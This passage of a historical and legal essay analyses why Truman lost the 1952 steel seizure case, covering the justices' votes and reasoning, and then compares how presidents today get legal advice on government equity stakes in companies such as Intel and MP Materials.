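Vinson certainly gave Truman private political advice while he was Chief Justice. Snyder very probably told Donovan that Truman had claimed Vinson's support for the seizure, because Ferrell says Donovan confirmed it. It is somewhat more likely than not that Vinson and Truman discussed the seizure beforehand and that Vinson was encouraging. They were close, Vinson believed presidents could do such things, and Snyder was in a position to hear about it. But the word of a single witness who disliked Vinson is not enough to establish this as fact.

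The evidence that Vinson promised a majority of the Court is much weaker, and writers should leave that claim out unless better evidence is found. There is also no good evidence that he changed Truman's mind. Even in Donovan's account, Truman brings up the assurance to answer Snyder's objections, which suggests that Truman had already decided or nearly decided.

If Vinson did say that the seizure was legal, Truman learned little from it. He could already have predicted Vinson's vote from the coal case and from Vinson's record during the war. He needed to know how the other eight justices would vote, and Vinson was a poor guide to that. No one had yet filed a lawsuit or written a brief, and the government's lawyers had not yet made the arguments that caused so much trouble before Judge Pine.

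Vinson also had little control over his colleagues. A chief justice has one vote, like every other justice, and can only try to persuade the rest. Truman had appointed Vinson hoping he could unite a quarreling Court, but he had not managed it. In the term that began in 1950, the justices issued 98 majority opinions and 60 dissents. Several of the justices Roosevelt had appointed did not regard Vinson as their equal in ability.

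Before the justices voted, according to Minow and Trienens, Clark told Vinson, "If you have four, I'll be the fifth." Vinson had only three votes: his own, Minton's and Stanley Reed's. Clark therefore did not strictly break his word by voting against Truman, though St. Clair and Gugin treat his vote as an about-face. The count also fits Mikva's memory that Vinson and Minton blamed Burton, who would have been the fourth vote.

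Another drawback of private advice from Vinson would have been that Truman could not have asked his lawyers to check it for mistakes, because he could not safely have told many people about it. If the steel companies had found out before 12 May, they could have demanded that Vinson withdraw from the case, and Truman might have lost one of the only three votes he received.

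## Why did the White House expect to win, and why did it lose?

Even without private advice from Vinson, the White House had reasons to expect to win, which Kayle described in 2003 as two predictions. The first was that a judge would probably weigh the harm to each side without deciding the constitutional question. The second was that the Supreme Court would uphold the president if it did reach that question. Truman would lose only if both predictions were wrong.

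Kayle was defending the White House, but Westwood, who worked for the steel companies, also remembered lawyers on both sides expecting the judge to avoid the constitutional question. Who had appointed the justices was public record. The White House's forecast was therefore reasonable, though it proved wrong twice within five weeks.

### Why a judge might have left the Constitution alone

A judge considering a preliminary injunction usually asks which side would suffer more while the case goes on, and whether money could repair the damage later. Courts also avoid ruling on constitutional questions when they can decide a case on narrower grounds. Both practices favored the government. A strike would stop steel production in the middle of a war, while the companies stood to lose only money. Kayle argued that the separate books kept during the seizure would show what the government owed the companies.

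The companies' lawyers feared much the same thing. Westwood says a final constitutional ruling at this stage seemed "most unlikely, not to say unthinkable." They also worried that a judge would send them to the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government and worked slowly.

Judge Holtzoff's refusal to halt the seizure on 9 April seemed to confirm all this. He was reluctant to overrule a president, and he held that the seizure alone did the companies no immediate harm. But he indicated that he might rule differently if they could show harm. Westwood took this to mean that the companies might have a case if Secretary Sawyer tried to change the workers' pay.

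Truman needed the threat of a raise to push the companies into a settlement, but making the threat more believable also made it easier for the companies to show that it harmed them. On 20 April, four days before the next hearing, Sawyer announced that he would order some increase, without setting the amount or the date. In his ruling, Pine noted that the cases were "in a materially different posture" from the one Holtzoff had considered.

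### Judge Pine decides the question anyway

The companies had asked Pine for an early trial. The Justice Department said it needed time to prepare, so Pine told the companies to ask for preliminary injunctions instead. That should have suited the government, because it returned the argument to the question of harm.

At the hearing on 24 April, the companies' lawyers talked about harm too. According to Korman, Pine had to prod them for some time before Charles Tuttle, who represented Armco Steel, attacked the claim of presidential power. Assistant Attorney General Baldridge then told Pine that the courts could not restrain the president. Pine asked whether that meant the president's power was unlimited, and Baldridge answered that it had two limits, elections and impeachment. When Pine said the next day that this sounded like an argument from expediency, Baldridge accepted the word and called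 it "expediency backed by power."

Kayle blames Baldridge for the defeat, saying that he goaded Judge Pine into ruling on the Constitution. But in Westwood's account, Pine had already surprised everyone early in the hearing by indicating that he would decide the constitutional issue, and the government's lawyers tried hard to steer him away from it. Westwood is more believable because he was an opponent. Baldridge probably made the defeat more conspicuous and embarrassing, but Pine was already heading toward a constitutional ruling.

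Pine ruled on 29 April. He wrote that the fundamental issue was whether the law authorized the seizure, and that he should decide it first. He found nothing in the Constitution that granted such a power or from which he could reasonably infer it. Congress had provided the Taft-Hartley Act for emergencies of this kind. He also found that the companies would suffer harm that money could not repair.

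Even a more cautious judge would have had difficulty with the government's argument that it could compensate the companies. As Justice Black later pointed out, earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything in the Court of Claims if the seizure was unlawful. The companies could therefore count on payment only if the seizure was legal, which was the question the government wanted the judge to avoid. It was also unclear how much they would be owed. When Solicitor General Perlman assured the Supreme Court that the companies could sue for damages, Vinson, the justice most sympathetic to the government, asked, "How are we to determine damage?"

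### The government gives up its second chance

The avoidance strategy could have survived Pine's ruling. On 30 April the Court of Appeals suspended his injunction by five votes to four. The majority (Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues, 1952) meant their order to preserve the higher courts' power to decide the case, and saw at least "a serious question" whether Pine was right. Westwood remembered the judges asking mostly about the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and less about the Constitution.

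Westwood thought the court of appeals would almost certainly have reversed Pine without a final ruling on the president's powers. It would also have left Sawyer free to raise wages. But the government had already announced that it would go straight to the Supreme Court. Westwood says this decision was made at the highest level and was possibly the government's great mistake.

He admits that he is speculating, and the government was not alone in controlling the timing. The companies filed their petition at 9 a.m. on 2 May, before the government's lawyers arrived with theirs. Still, the Supreme Court would have found it harder to take the case early if the government had objected. Two justices, Burton and Frankfurter, voted against taking it even though both sides had asked.

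Perlman had also weakened his position on wages. Under questioning in the Court of Appeals on 1 May, he agreed that the government would not change working conditions before it filed its petition. This delayed any change by only a day or so. But Westwood points out that if the government could wait until the case reached the Supreme Court, it would have trouble explaining why it could not wait a little longer.

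On 3 May the Supreme Court took the case. Its order, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. Et Al. v. Sawyer* (1952), left the mills with Sawyer and barred him from changing "any term or condition of employment." According to Korman, the union and the companies had just reached an agreement in principle at the White House. The order ended those talks, and Westwood describes the later bargaining as "shadow boxing."

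The justices' wage freeze gave the companies what their lawyers wanted most, a month before the Court ruled on anything else. If Sawyer had raised wages, the union would have started every later negotiation from the higher figure, even if the companies won in court.

Feller, who wrote the union's brief against the freeze, thought the Court could have avoided a constitutional ruling by not ordering it. He is right that the freeze took away the companies' reason to settle. But without it, Sawyer could have imposed the raise while the justices were still deciding whether he had any right to control the mills.

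### How friendly was the Supreme Court?

The White House could still hope that the justices would defer to the president. Korman finds it hard to imagine a Court in the country's history more likely to uphold a claim of power by Truman. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices. Eight were Democrats, and nearly all had worked in the executive branch. The Court under Vinson had also shown a strong commitment to restraint in national security cases.

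The table compares each justice's background with his vote and his main reason for it.

| Justice | Appointing president | Reason to expect support | Vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinson | Truman | Close friend; ran wartime economic controls | For Truman | A president must carry out the defense programs Congress has funded |
| Minton | Truman | Old friend from the Senate | For Truman | The president has the power to defend the country |
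| Reed | Roosevelt | Former Solicitor General | For Truman | The seizure was temporary and Congress could still act |
| Burton | Truman | Sat beside Truman in the Senate | Against | Congress had left seizure out of Taft-Hartley |
| Clark | Truman | Truman's former Attorney General | Against | Congress had laid down procedures that Truman did not follow |
| Jackson | Roosevelt | Defended Roosevelt's 1941 seizure | Against | Truman acted against the will of Congress |
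| Black | Roosevelt | Supported Truman's hard Senate race in 1940 | Against | Truman was making law, which is the job of Congress |
| Frankfurter | Roosevelt | Informal adviser to Roosevelt | Against | Congress had deliberately withheld the power |
| Douglas | Roosevelt | Former head of a federal agency | Against | Only Congress can pay for seized property, so only Congress can authorize the seizure |

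Truman needed five votes. He had appointed four of the justices, and Reed, a Roosevelt appointee, supported him. Truman would have won five to four if his four appointees had all done the same, but two of them, Burton and Clark, voted against him.

Personal loyalty to Truman seems to have counted for very little, even among the justices who supported him, and may have won him only one vote. Abner Mikva, Minton's clerk, told Hileman and colleagues that Minton saw the case as a simple question of loyalty to the president. But Howard Trienens, who clerked for Vinson, thought Vinson would have voted the same way whoever was president, because he had carried out seizures himself during the war. Reed told his colleagues that the president's role as commander in chief gave him the power to seize the mills.

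The justices' past statements were also a poor guide to how they would vote. Jackson had defended the seizure of the North American Aviation plant in 1941, and Minton was upset that he now seemed to be changing sides. When Minton confronted him, Jackson reportedly replied, "But I was Attorney General then, and I'm a justice now." Minton's secretary told this story to an interviewer in 1968, so the wording may not be exact, but it fits what Jackson wrote in his opinion about his earlier advocacy. On decision day, Vinson read some of Jackson's 1941 statement aloud, and the courtroom, including Jackson, laughed when he remarked that Jackson had put his position as forcefully then as he usually did now.

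Jackson was speaking for a client in 1941, and so was Clark when he wrote as Attorney General about the president's emergency powers. Both men knew the arguments for presidential power and had used them in public, but an adviser in 1952 could not safely assume that they would find those arguments convincing as judges.

Burton and Black had served in the Senate with Truman. According to their former clerks, both came away with great respect for the powers of Congress. Charles Hileman, who worked for Burton, could not recall him ever mentioning that it was hard to vote against a friend. But Minton had been a senator too, and he voted to uphold the seizure, so experience in Congress does not explain the votes on its own.

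### What the justices said in private

Even Justice Burton misjudged his colleagues. Shortly before the case was argued, he had lunch with Vinson, Black, Reed, Clark and Minton. In a diary entry of 10 May that St. Clair and Gugin quote, he wrote that he felt "largely alone" in thinking Truman could not seize the mills in the face of Taft-Hartley. Five colleagues ended up siding with him, including Black and Clark, who had been at the lunch.

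Burton's mistake is easy to understand, because this was his regular lunch group. It included all three justices who would vote for Truman, but not Frankfurter, Douglas or Jackson. If a justice could be so wrong two days before the argument, the White House had little chance of predicting the vote in April.

The argument opened on 12 May, and the justices' questions gave a clearer picture. John W. Davis, the 79-year-old who had been the Democratic candidate for president in 1924, spoke for the companies, and the justices hardly interrupted him. According to the transcript, he said it was worse for Truman to create a new weapon when he already had Taft-Hartley, though he did not claim that Truman had to use it.

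Davis also answered the complaint that Taft-Hartley was too slow. Truman had said on 8 April that a board would need a week or two just to report. Davis pointed out that in a longshoremen's strike, the government had obtained an injunction three days after appointing a board. In a strike in the nonferrous metals industry, the process had taken five days.

Perlman had a much harder time. Black, Douglas, Frankfurter, Jackson and Burton pressed him again and again on where Truman's power to seize the mills came from and why he had not used Taft-Hartley. At one point Perlman had to ask for time to finish an answer. He argued that the country was at war in all but name. Frankfurter replied that the government could not both deny that the country was at war and claim the president's war powers.

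The justices met alone on 16 May for nearly four hours. Most of what historians know about the meeting comes from Douglas's notes. Vinson spoke first and defended the seizure, citing history, the fighting in Korea and the country's commitments to NATO. He pointed out that Truman had reported to Congress and that Congress had done nothing. Black answered that most of this was irrelevant, because taking the mills without a statute was lawmaking.

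Reed wanted to leave the mills with Truman for the time being and see what Congress did. Frankfurter would also have preferred to avoid the constitutional question, but thought the Court could not. Burton talked mainly about Taft-Hartley. Clark said Truman could have dealt with the strike by "two methods not involving seizure." He thought a president probably could seize plants in wartime, but he did not regard Korea as a war. Minton, who spoke last, pounded the table and said the troops needed bullets.

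Jackson's remarks best show why the forecast was wrong. He told the others that if a president declared an emergency, he would accept the president's judgment. The White House had expected this deference. But Jackson thought the real question was what a president could lawfully do in an emergency, and he did not defer on that at all, saying, "[He] can throw the Constitution overboard, but we can't."

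Jackson was ready to assume that Truman was right about the danger and still voted against him, so better evidence about ammunition would not have changed his vote. It might have mattered more to Clark, who wrote that a president's independent power depends on how grave the situation is, but only where Congress has not laid down a procedure.

### Jackson's three categories

Each of the six justices in the majority wrote an opinion. Black delivered the opinion of the Court, which held that the president's authority to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution and came from neither. Only Douglas shared his view that a president could never seize property without a statute. Jackson called Black's opinion "the least common denominator" on which five of them could agree.

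Later courts and historians have paid more attention to Jackson's own opinion. He measured a president's power by what Congress had done about the subject and sorted cases into three categories.

1. The president acts with the approval of Congress, which it may give openly or by implication. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus everything Congress can give him. Anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
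2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only his own authority, but he and Congress may share power over the subject, or nobody may be sure who has it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight." The result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against what Congress wants, whether Congress has said so directly or made it clear in other ways. He has his own authority minus whatever authority Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold him only if it decides that Congress has no power to interfere.

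Truman's lawyers admitted that no statute authorized the seizure, which ruled out the first category. Jackson ruled out the second because Congress had passed at least three laws with procedures inconsistent with the seizure. That left the third, where Truman could win only if Congress could not limit a president's power to seize steel mills. Jackson thought it plainly could, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies.

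The categories show why Congress's earlier choices mattered more than the justices' feelings about Truman. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for emergencies, and Black, Frankfurter, Jackson and Burton all relied on that history. If Congress had never considered seizures in labor disputes, the case would have fallen in the twilight zone, and a sympathetic justice would have had room to rule for Truman. Instead, to uphold the seizure, even a justice who trusted Truman and believed him about the danger in Korea had to explain why a president could use a power Congress had decided not to give him.

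Vinson argued that Congress had approved treaties and voted money for weapons, and that the president had a duty to carry out those decisions, which required steel. Under Taft-Hartley, he reasoned, a president "may" ask for an injunction, so Truman was free not to. Truman had also promised to abide by whatever Congress decided about the seizure. James Paul, one of Vinson's clerks, still felt in 2007 that Jackson had never really answered these arguments.

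Vinson's point about the word "may" is good, and even Davis conceded it, but Vinson's larger argument has a weakness. Almost everything a government does in wartime needs steel, fuel, transport or labor. If voting money for weapons implied permission to seize whatever helps produce them, Congress could hardly pay for an army without also handing over control of the economy. It would also be hard to explain why Congress had passed so many seizure laws with careful limits.

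Truman did not help Vinson's argument either. While the justices were still deliberating, he told reporters that neither Congress nor the courts could take away his power of seizure. A spokesman later issued a clarification. Westwood thought Truman could hardly have made the danger of his claim clearer.

### How nine friendly votes can fail together

If someone in the White House had considered the justices one by one and found each more likely than not to support the president, that approach would still have overstated his chances. The following illustration uses invented numbers, and there is no sign that anyone in 1952 made such a calculation.

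If each of the nine justices independently had a 70% chance of voting for the president, he would have about a 90% chance of winning. This is the sum of his chances of getting exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine votes. The chance of each total is the number of ways the justices could produce it, multiplied by the probability of each way.

Now suppose all nine justices are considering the same important question, such as whether Congress has already refused to give the president this power. Three times in four, the answer helps him and every justice has an 80% chance of supporting him. One time in four, it hurts him and every justice's chance drops to 40%. Each justice's average chance is still 70% (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%).

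He wins about 98% of the time if the answer helps and about 27% of the time if it hurts. His overall chance is three quarters of 98% plus one quarter of 27%, or about 80%.

| | Independent votes | One shared question |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of each vote | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of winning | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of losing | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of getting three votes or fewer | 2.5% | 12% |

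The risk of losing doubles, even though no individual justice looks less likely to side with Truman. The risk of losing as badly as he did, with only three votes, rises nearly fivefold.

The justices' votes in 1952 were more connected than independent, because every justice was considering the same votes in Congress and the same statutes. At least one vote, Clark's, also depended directly on the others if he really had promised Vinson to be the fifth vote once Vinson had four. When Truman lost Burton's vote, he may therefore have lost Clark's too, and with them the case.

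The two steps of the White House forecast also depended on each other. A judge who thinks a seizure is plainly illegal will be less willing to accept reasons for leaving it in place. Marshall Small, Douglas's clerk, suspected that the justices might have avoided the question if the government had claimed less power. The link was imperfect, since Burton and Frankfurter tried to keep the case off the Court's calendar and then voted against Truman. But the White House should not have counted avoidance and deference as separate ways to win, because the lack of support from Congress could defeat both.

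### Did public opinion matter?

William Rehnquist clerked for Jackson in 1952 and later became Chief Justice. In an interview on 30 October 2002, published in *President Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (2003), the law professor Ken Gormley asked him whether public opinion had influenced the ruling. "I think it did," Rehnquist said. He thought the government's extreme claims before Pine had made terrible headlines and started the case off badly. He also remembered people feeling ambivalent about the Korean War, in which soldiers were dying while people at home lived with few of the restrictions of the Second World War.

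Nearly every major newspaper attacked the seizure, and many compared Truman to a dictator. The Washington Post predicted that it would be remembered as one of the "most high-handed acts" by a president. The steel companies paid for an expensive publicity campaign, and Truman was already very unpopular. Mikva, who clerked for a justice who voted for Truman, thought the case might have gone differently if 70% or 80% of the country had approved of the president.

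The justices were also aware of politics. In May 1952, the month they discussed the steel case, Frankfurter had lunch with the clerks. One of them asked why the Court was not deciding a case on school segregation. By Mikva's account, Frankfurter was amazed that anyone would want such a ruling in an election year. Small remembered the conversation similarly.

But Frankfurter was talking about when to decide a case, and he had voted not to hear the steel case yet. His remark doesn't show that newspapers changed his mind about who was right. Rehnquist was not at the justices' conference on 16 May, and the remarks Douglas wrote down there are about statutes, Korea and the Constitution. The three justices who voted for Truman had read the same headlines. Congress had also rejected a seizure power in 1947, long before there was any public opinion about this seizure.

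Public opinion more likely worked indirectly. Clark would have found it harder to say "this is not war in Korea" if the country had been living as it did in 1943. The justices would also have found it harder to stop a popular president, and might have looked longer for a way to avoid the question. Clark seems the most likely to have changed his vote, since he was the least willing of the six to reject emergency powers outright. But Truman needed two more votes, and Clark's was only one. Truman's unpopularity probably made it easier for the justices to rule against him, but it wasn't the main reason they did.

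The White House could have taken this into account beforehand. Truman's unpopularity and the public's weariness with the war were already well known on 8 April. If his advisers expected the justices to defer because the country was in danger, they should have asked how many people outside the government felt that it was.

### What losing cost

At least one steel company decided not to sue because winning would bring on a strike. Howard Holtzman, a lawyer for the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, told Feller that the company had considered joining the lawsuit until its managers imagined telling the board of directors that they had won a great victory and that the men were out on strike.

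The strike that began on 2 June lasted 53 days. Korman puts the losses at 21 million tons of steel and $400 million in wages. About 600,000 steelworkers were out, and the steel shortage put more than 1.4 million people in other industries out of work. Weapons production fell by a third.

The effect of this on the soldiers in Korea is harder to judge. General James Van Fleet, who came home from the war in March 1953, reported that his troops had been short of ammunition in the summer and early fall of 1952. The timing is consistent with a link, but Korman takes the report from Truman's memoirs, and Truman was still angry about the ruling when he wrote them. Murphy told Hess that he saw no disaster of the kind the White House had feared.

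Truman could have asked for a Taft-Hartley injunction at any time during the strike, but he decided that the union would resent it too much. On 10 June he asked Congress for a law that would let him seize the mills. Congress refused and voted to request that he use Taft-Hartley, which he still would not do. The White House had told the courts that the country could not survive a steel strike, but it let this one last more than seven weeks even though a legal way to suspend it was available.

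The two sides settled on 24 July. The workers got a raise of 21 cents an hour, and the companies got a price increase of $5.20 a ton, less than half the $12 they had asked for. The union had originally wanted double pay on Sundays, and the Wage Stabilization Board had recommended time and a quarter, but the workers got time and an eighth.

The companies had advertised that they would never accept a "compulsory union shop." To avoid that label, the negotiators agreed that every new worker had to join the union but could withdraw between the fifteenth and thirtieth day on the job. Feller says this right was in the fine print, where it was easy to miss, and that few workers ever used it.

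According to Korman, these terms were very close to those the two sides had almost agreed on at the White House on 3 May. The strike had cost the average steelworker about $670 in wages. At 21 cents an hour, he would need about 3,200 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to earn it back.

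## How does a president get legal advice on taking control of a company today?

Truman's White House got most of its legal advice on steel from Solicitor General Perlman, whose department relied on an old memorandum. A president seeking control of a company today could consult far more lawyers, including an office in the Justice Department that exists largely to answer such questions. But no statute requires a president to ask them or to wait for an answer. Since the summer of 2025, the federal government has bought stakes in dozens of companies, and its lawyers have not publicly explained the legal basis for all of those purchases.

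### From the agency to the Justice Department

Legal work on a plan usually starts in the agency that would carry it out. The agency's general counsel, its chief lawyer, looks for a statute that grants the power and for money that Congress has provided. The White House Counsel, who has Charles Murphy's old job without the speechwriting, advises the president on the legal risks and resolves disputes among agency lawyers. The Senate does not confirm the Counsel, and the Counsel's advice is not binding. A draft executive order goes to the Office of Management and Budget, the successor to the Bureau of the Budget, and then to the Justice Department, much as it did in Truman's day.

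Hard legal questions normally go to the Office of Legal Counsel. The Attorney General has been required to give the president legal opinions since 1789, and now delegates nearly all of that work to this small office. McGrath made it a separate division in 1951, and it had a different name in 1952.

David Barron, then the office's acting head, described how the office should prepare its advice in a 2010 memorandum. An agency asking for advice normally sends its own written analysis. The office asks other affected agencies for their views, and senior lawyers review the draft. Barron told the staff to give their best reading of the law rather than argue for whatever the administration wanted to do.

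Barron also told them to avoid giving opinions on things the government had already done. The Office of Legal Counsel repeated that rule in a footnote to an opinion about Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run a national semiconductor research center. The office wrote that it ordinarily "avoids opining on the legality of past conduct," but it made an exception in this case. According to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had voided Natcast's funding agreement before the Justice Department issued the opinion justifying his decision.

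Even at its best, the office tells a president only what its lawyers think the law is, often on questions that no court will ever hear. It does not predict how a court would rule. A president who wants to know how the justices will vote is better off asking the Solicitor General, whose staff argue before them regularly. In 1952 the White House got both a legal opinion and a prediction from Perlman.

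### Who has to follow an opinion, and who gets to read it

Agencies have long treated the office's written opinions as binding. In February 2025 Trump went further, signing an executive order that requires federal employees to follow the president's and the Attorney General's reading of the law, even at agencies Congress set up to be independent. The president and the Attorney General can overrule the office, and Congress and the courts don't have to follow its opinions.

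An opinion also protects officials who rely on it in good faith. They have little reason to fear prosecution, because the Justice Department would have to charge them for following its own legal advice.

The office publishes some opinions and keeps many secret, and judges have mostly allowed this. In August 2026 it concluded that executive privilege, the right presidents claim to keep their communications with advisers from Congress and the courts, may cover advisers outside the government (Wright and Ganapathy 2026, *What OLC's Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector*). Senate Democrats worried that the administration could use the opinion to obstruct oversight of the White House, according to Law360's *Dems Say DOJ Opinion Aims To Foil Oversight Of White House*. A president could now take advice about a company from a friend in business and refuse, with the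 Justice Department's support, to tell Congress what the friend said.

### The government becomes a shareholder

The purchases of 2025 and 2026 gave the government a share of private businesses, usually without a statute that mentions buying shares, so they are a good test of how the advice works. They were not seizures, since the companies signed contracts, most of them got money, and their managers stayed in charge.

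In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which runs a rare earths mine in California. That August the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and became its largest shareholder. By November 2026 it had stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026).

Congress has let a few agencies buy shares in companies, including the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration (Taylor-Kale, 2026). In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale, who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon until 2025, says earlier administrations used the laws the Trump administration now uses to take stakes in companies only for support such as grants, loans and subsidies.

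The Trump administration evidently saw a gap in its authority, because its budget office sought a law to let the Pentagon buy shares. Congress did not pass one. Accounts differ on when the administration made the request. Press (2026), in the Lawfare article *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, says it came at the start of the administration, before the first deal. Defense One (2026) reported that Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said it came after the deals. There may have been two requests. If Press's dates are right, the administration asked for the power, did not get it, and then concluded that it already had it.

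Reed took the request as a sign that the administration thought its authority was uncertain. This inference is fair but not conclusive, because careful lawyers often ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

### The budget office's memo

In September 2026 the news site Semafor described the legal opinion behind the Pentagon's purchases. *'This pushes the boundaries'* (Mueller, 2026) reported that the opinion justified stakes in more than half a dozen companies. Burris's summary of the report, *White House legal memo fuels fears over Trump's misuse of Pentagon funds*, said that Mark Paoletta, the general counsel of the Office of Management and Budget, wrote the opinion. The Pentagon had asked the White House for help before the MP Materials deal. Paoletta answered that the Pentagon could spend the money because it was dealing with a national security threat. He cited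 the Defense Production Act, a 2017 law and the president's constitutional powers.

Burris gives no date for Paoletta's memo, but he probably finished it before the Pentagon signed with MP Materials, since the Pentagon had asked for help with that deal. Northey and Cama (2026) reported in *Congress weighs legislation to cover Trump mineral deals* that at a hearing seven months after the deal, senators from both parties were still urging the administration to finish a legal opinion on the stakes. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, told them he had relied on the department's own general counsel and would push to get the opinions to Congress. If Paoletta had already written his memo, the committee that oversees the Pentagon apparently did not have it.

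The budget office was an odd choice for this job. Its general counsel works for the agency that carries out the president's spending plans, and the counsel's opinion does not bind the Pentagon the way a Justice Department opinion would. The innocent explanation is that the hardest question was about money. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, and violating it can be a crime. Reed feared that the MP Materials deal broke the Act by depending on future appropriations, according to Breaking Defense's *Dem lawmakers raise questions over Pentagon's equity deal with rare earth producer*. A former Pentagon official told Semafor that colleagues had expected the Act to be an "insurmountable" hurdle. Officials with that concern would want written advice from the people who control the budget.

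### The dispute over the statutes

Press concluded that the Pentagon's stakes were "probably not" lawful. He wrote eleven days before Semafor described the memo, so he had to work out the government's likely arguments himself. The table gives the two he considered most fully.

| Possible basis | How it might allow a purchase of shares | Press's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Section 303 of the Defense Production Act | The president may "make provision" for buying services the defense industry needs, or for developing production. Raising capital could count as either. | In 1951 the phrase referred to contracts for raw materials. The president must also certify a shortage and notify Congress. |
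| The Industrial Base Fund, a pool of Pentagon money for suppliers | The statute did not limit the form of the spending, and in 2025 Congress voted billions for "investments." | In December 2025 Congress listed the permitted forms and left out shares. |

Press's best argument about the Defense Production Act rests on Title II of the original Korean War law. Title II contained the requisition powers that Truman chose not to use in 1952, and Congress let it expire in 1953. Press reasons that much of Title II would have been pointless if the government could already acquire interests in companies under the vaguer words of section 303. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because requisitioning property from an unwilling owner is very different from buying new shares from a willing company.

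The procedural objection is harder to answer. Section 303 requires Congress to authorize spending above $50 million in advance, and each of the Pentagon's stakes was larger than that. The president can waive this requirement to avert a shortage, but had not disclosed a waiver when Press wrote.

The December 2025 list weakens the legal case for later deals more than the case for the MP Materials deal, which came five months before the list. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion stake in the missile business of L3Harris, a defense contractor. If the Pentagon's lawyers relied on the Industrial Base Fund, they were using a statute that Congress had just amended without including the purchase of shares.

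The administration has mostly defended the stakes on policy grounds. At the February hearing, Cadenazzi described the MP Materials deal as a response to "a failed market-based approach" under which China had come to dominate rare earths. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, supported limited use of such deals but asked to see the legal opinions. Taylor-Kale also thinks government stakes can be useful. These policy arguments don't establish that the Pentagon had the power to buy the stakes, and Truman's lawyers also had a strong policy case.

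In *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller 2026), a person familiar with the process says that Congress showed the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lacked the power to take equity in companies by declining to pass the Pentagon's proposals. This is weaker evidence than Congress's inaction was in the 1952 steel case, because bills fail for many reasons, whereas the House had voted down a seizure power in 1947.

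Congress has since moved toward allowing some stakes within limits. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed an account for these stakes at the Office of Strategic Capital, starting with $250 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). That amount would not have covered even the MP Materials stake. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that such rules make a bad policy permanent.

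### The Intel lawsuit

The steel companies sued at once. But a company that has just received government money has little reason to sue, and Press explains that courts rarely let anyone else do so. He thinks courts might hear a case from rival contractors who argue that the Pentagon cannot choose fairly between suppliers when it owns part of one.

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, found another way to challenge the government's stake in the company. He brought a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because its directors will not. He filed it in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 5 March 2026 against defendants including Lutnick and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). Most of the $8.9 billion that the government counted as payment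 for its shares was grant money it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. Paisner argues that no law let the government demand stock in return, and calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure.

On 10 April the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). In late November, documents from the case suggested that the department had told Intel the stake was not negotiable. Stan reported in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (2026) that a judge would hear the case on 10 December 2026.

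The documents make the purchase of Intel shares look more like a taking and less like an investment. They may embarrass the administration, but it needed legal authority to buy the shares whether or not it pressured Intel.

### Forecasts and briefs

Truman needed to know whether the courts would let him keep the mills. To answer honestly, his lawyers would have had to predict who would sue, which judge might hear the case, what the other side would argue, and how likely the government was to lose. A president can also ask for a brief, which makes the best argument that a plan is legal. A brief is done properly if a lawyer can present it in court without embarrassment.

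Governments need both briefs and forecasts, and writing a brief isn't dishonest. But reading a brief as a forecast is a mistake, one the White House may have made in 1952 with Tom Clark's paper on emergency powers.

The dates on the documents only partly show whether legal advice guided a decision or justified one already made. On 3 March 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that orders under the Defense Production Act override contrary state law (National Law Review, *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Ten days later the Energy Department used the Act to order an oil company, Sable Offshore, to restart operations that California regulators had kept shut. *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker, 2026) says the opinion provided "legal backing" for the order. Because the gap was so short, officials had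 very likely decided what they wanted before the lawyers finished.

The question the client asked is more revealing. Murphy and Steelman asked for the best way to keep the mills running, which almost guaranteed a brief. Asking what would make them lose would have produced a different kind of answer. A forecaster also has to spend time on the strongest point against the client, and advice that skips it is a brief, whatever its title. In 1952 that point was the 1947 vote, and for the Pentagon's stakes it is the administration's own failed request for a law.

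The confidence of the advice is another clue. Murphy remembered hearing the phrase "no reasonable doubt" from the Justice Department, which leaves out the odds and any fact that might change the answer.

It also matters whether earlier lawyers looked at the same statute and said no. A former official of the Office of Strategic Capital was "surprised that the current team has discovered the authority" in the Defense Production Act. By Press's account, only the interpretation had changed. That usually happens because somebody wanted a different answer, though the earlier lawyers may have been too timid.

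Secrecy is a poor basis for judging a president's legal advice. The steel companies would have wanted to read a frank memorandum on the weaknesses of Truman's case, so a president has good reason not to publish a candid prediction of how the courts will rule. A published opinion is more likely to argue the president's side.

By most of these tests, Paoletta's memo was a brief. The Pentagon had a deal in mind and wanted help getting past the legal obstacles. It may not have needed much of a forecast, because hardly anyone could sue.

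### Does the Office of Legal Counsel ever stop a president?

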